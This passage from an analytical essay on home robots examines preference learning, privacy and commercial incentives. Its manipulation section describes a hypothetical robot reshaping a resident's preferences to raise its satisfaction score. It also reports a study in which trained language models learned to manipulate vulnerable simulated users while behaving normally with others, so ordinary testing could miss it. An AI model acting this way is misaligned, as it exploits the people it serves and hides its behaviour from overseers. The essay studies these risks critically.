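All four strategies in the table assume that a machine should find out what people prefer and act on it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong target. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and those preferences change with the setting. If someone watches television until one in the morning but sincerely wants to be asleep by eleven, a robot that learned only from behaviour would help them keep watching.

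More recording won't necessarily show a robot what a resident values. In the formula for noisily rational choice, the probability of each option depends on β · r(c), the person's reliability multiplied by the option's reward. If both numbers change sign, the product stays the same. The formula therefore makes identical predictions for a resident who likes quiet and acts on it, and for one who hates quiet and consistently acts against their own wishes. The second resident is implausible, but a robot can't learn that from any amount of footage. It needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring the simplest explanation isn't enough to supply them.

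They also point out that some choices have no answer for a machine to discover. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home may find the options impossible to compare. Other choices depend on circumstances, because people often adapt their wishes to what is available, including under oppression. A live-in worker who has stopped wanting evenings off may have given up on getting them.

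Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty, help people think through hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, let their values change, and refuse to harm others. Everyone affected would set these standards by agreement. This would give guests and domestic workers a say that they don't have when a robot serves whoever bought it, though it is unclear who would organise the negotiations.

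This objection weakens the case for recording homes, because a company can teach the standards of good assistance through text and human judgements, much as Kutasov and colleagues did. But the assistant would still need some private information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such an assistant would have to learn each user's preferences, and that learning a simple reward is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. Deciding when to vacuum is surely another such task. Respecting someone's deeper values might even require more intimate knowledge than predicting their choices, because the robot has to learn that the late-night viewer wishes they slept more, although the viewer could tell it so.

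A stored preference model can also go out of date, so a robot may keep acting on a conclusion about someone after that person has changed. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed treating privacy as part of an assistance game, list this as an unsolved problem. Engineers need better ways to erase one conclusion without damaging the rest of the model.

### Does a good preference model make manipulation easier?

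A machine can satisfy people's preferences by doing what they want or by changing their preferences to match what it does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish between the two. Suppose a robot can arrange an enjoyable evening with friends 60% of the time, because friends are often busy, but an enjoyable evening of television 95% of the time. If its score is the share of evenings on which the resident gets what they wanted, it gains up to 35 percentage points by gradually making the resident prefer television. This requires no intent to harm, and the resident may report being very satisfied.

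Experiments with chatbots suggest that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate.

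Evidence that personal information makes persuasion more effective is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, gender and politics, it was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, its advantage wasn't statistically significant. But in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an experiment with about 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising arguments changed opinions by less than one percentage point on average. How the developers trained and instructed the model mattered far more.

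These experiments involved strangers arguing about politics for a few minutes. A home robot might know when its owner is tired or lonely, and could try to persuade them every evening for years. Nobody has tested persuasion under those conditions, and it would be hard to do so ethically. The small effect in the larger study is a reason to doubt that a list of someone's tastes gives a company much power over their opinions. It is less reassuring about purchases, because knowing that a family has nearly run out of nappies is most of what a seller needs to make a sale.

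In an assistance game, the robot has no reason to change what people want, but only because the model assumes that their preferences, represented by θ, are fixed from the start. A robot that treated its owner's preferences as permanent would also resist changes the owner had chosen, such as becoming a vegetarian.

A more practical response is to limit what the robot may do with what it learns. A vacuum that has learned when people want quiet can do little with that information except avoid running at those times. The risk grows when the same preference model also chooses products, news or companions for someone. Keeping the model on the device stops advertisers from querying it directly, but if the manufacturer earns a commission on groceries, the robot can still steer its owner towards them without sending any data out.

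### Have buyers rewarded loyal assistants?

Russell expects commercial pressure to lead companies to solve value learning. In the slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, he illustrates these "strong economic incentives" with photo labelling and asks whether all mistakes are equally serious.

In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas, a mistake far more hurtful than confusing two breeds of dog. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. In 2023, The New York Times found that the app still couldn't find gorillas in people's pictures. Google certainly had an incentive to avoid repeating the mistake, but blocking a word was cheaper than teaching the software which mistakes hurt people. The app also stayed popular. If a robot cooked a cat, its maker might similarly add a rule about cats.

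The household scandals described earlier don't really test Russell's prediction that one disaster could close the industry, because they came from hackers, contractors and careless storage. A robot that misjudges what a family values might frighten buyers more.

Russell also forecast that users will trust only an assistant whose primary obligation is to them. Buyers have had a few chances to reward such products. Mycroft, an open-source speaker that its makers presented as a private alternative to the Echo, ran out of money in 2023 before delivering to all its backers, although its chief executive blamed much of this on a patent lawsuit. iRobot went bankrupt despite good privacy ratings, for reasons that had little to do with privacy. Apple is the best example in Russell's favor, since it has limited its use of Siri recordings and remains extremely successful. But people buy iPhones for many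 reasons, and it would be a stretch to credit Siri's privacy for that success.

Collecting more data hasn't clearly led to commercial success either. Amazon had the Echo recordings, an advertising business and hundreds of millions of devices, but its devices division still lost billions of dollars. Buyers seem to have rewarded convenience at a low price. That indirectly favours data collection when a company uses the data to subsidise the product, as Tau does, but it would equally favour a private product that was cheap and easy to use.

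Russell is therefore probably right that companies have an incentive to learn what their customers want, at least well enough to be convenient. The evidence that they have an incentive to use that knowledge only for the customer is much weaker. A model that predicts which groceries a family will like is valuable to the family, but also to a shop that would pay to be recommended. A company that sells a robot for $20,000 needs the shop's money less than one that charges $30 an hour, but it can still accept payment from the shop.
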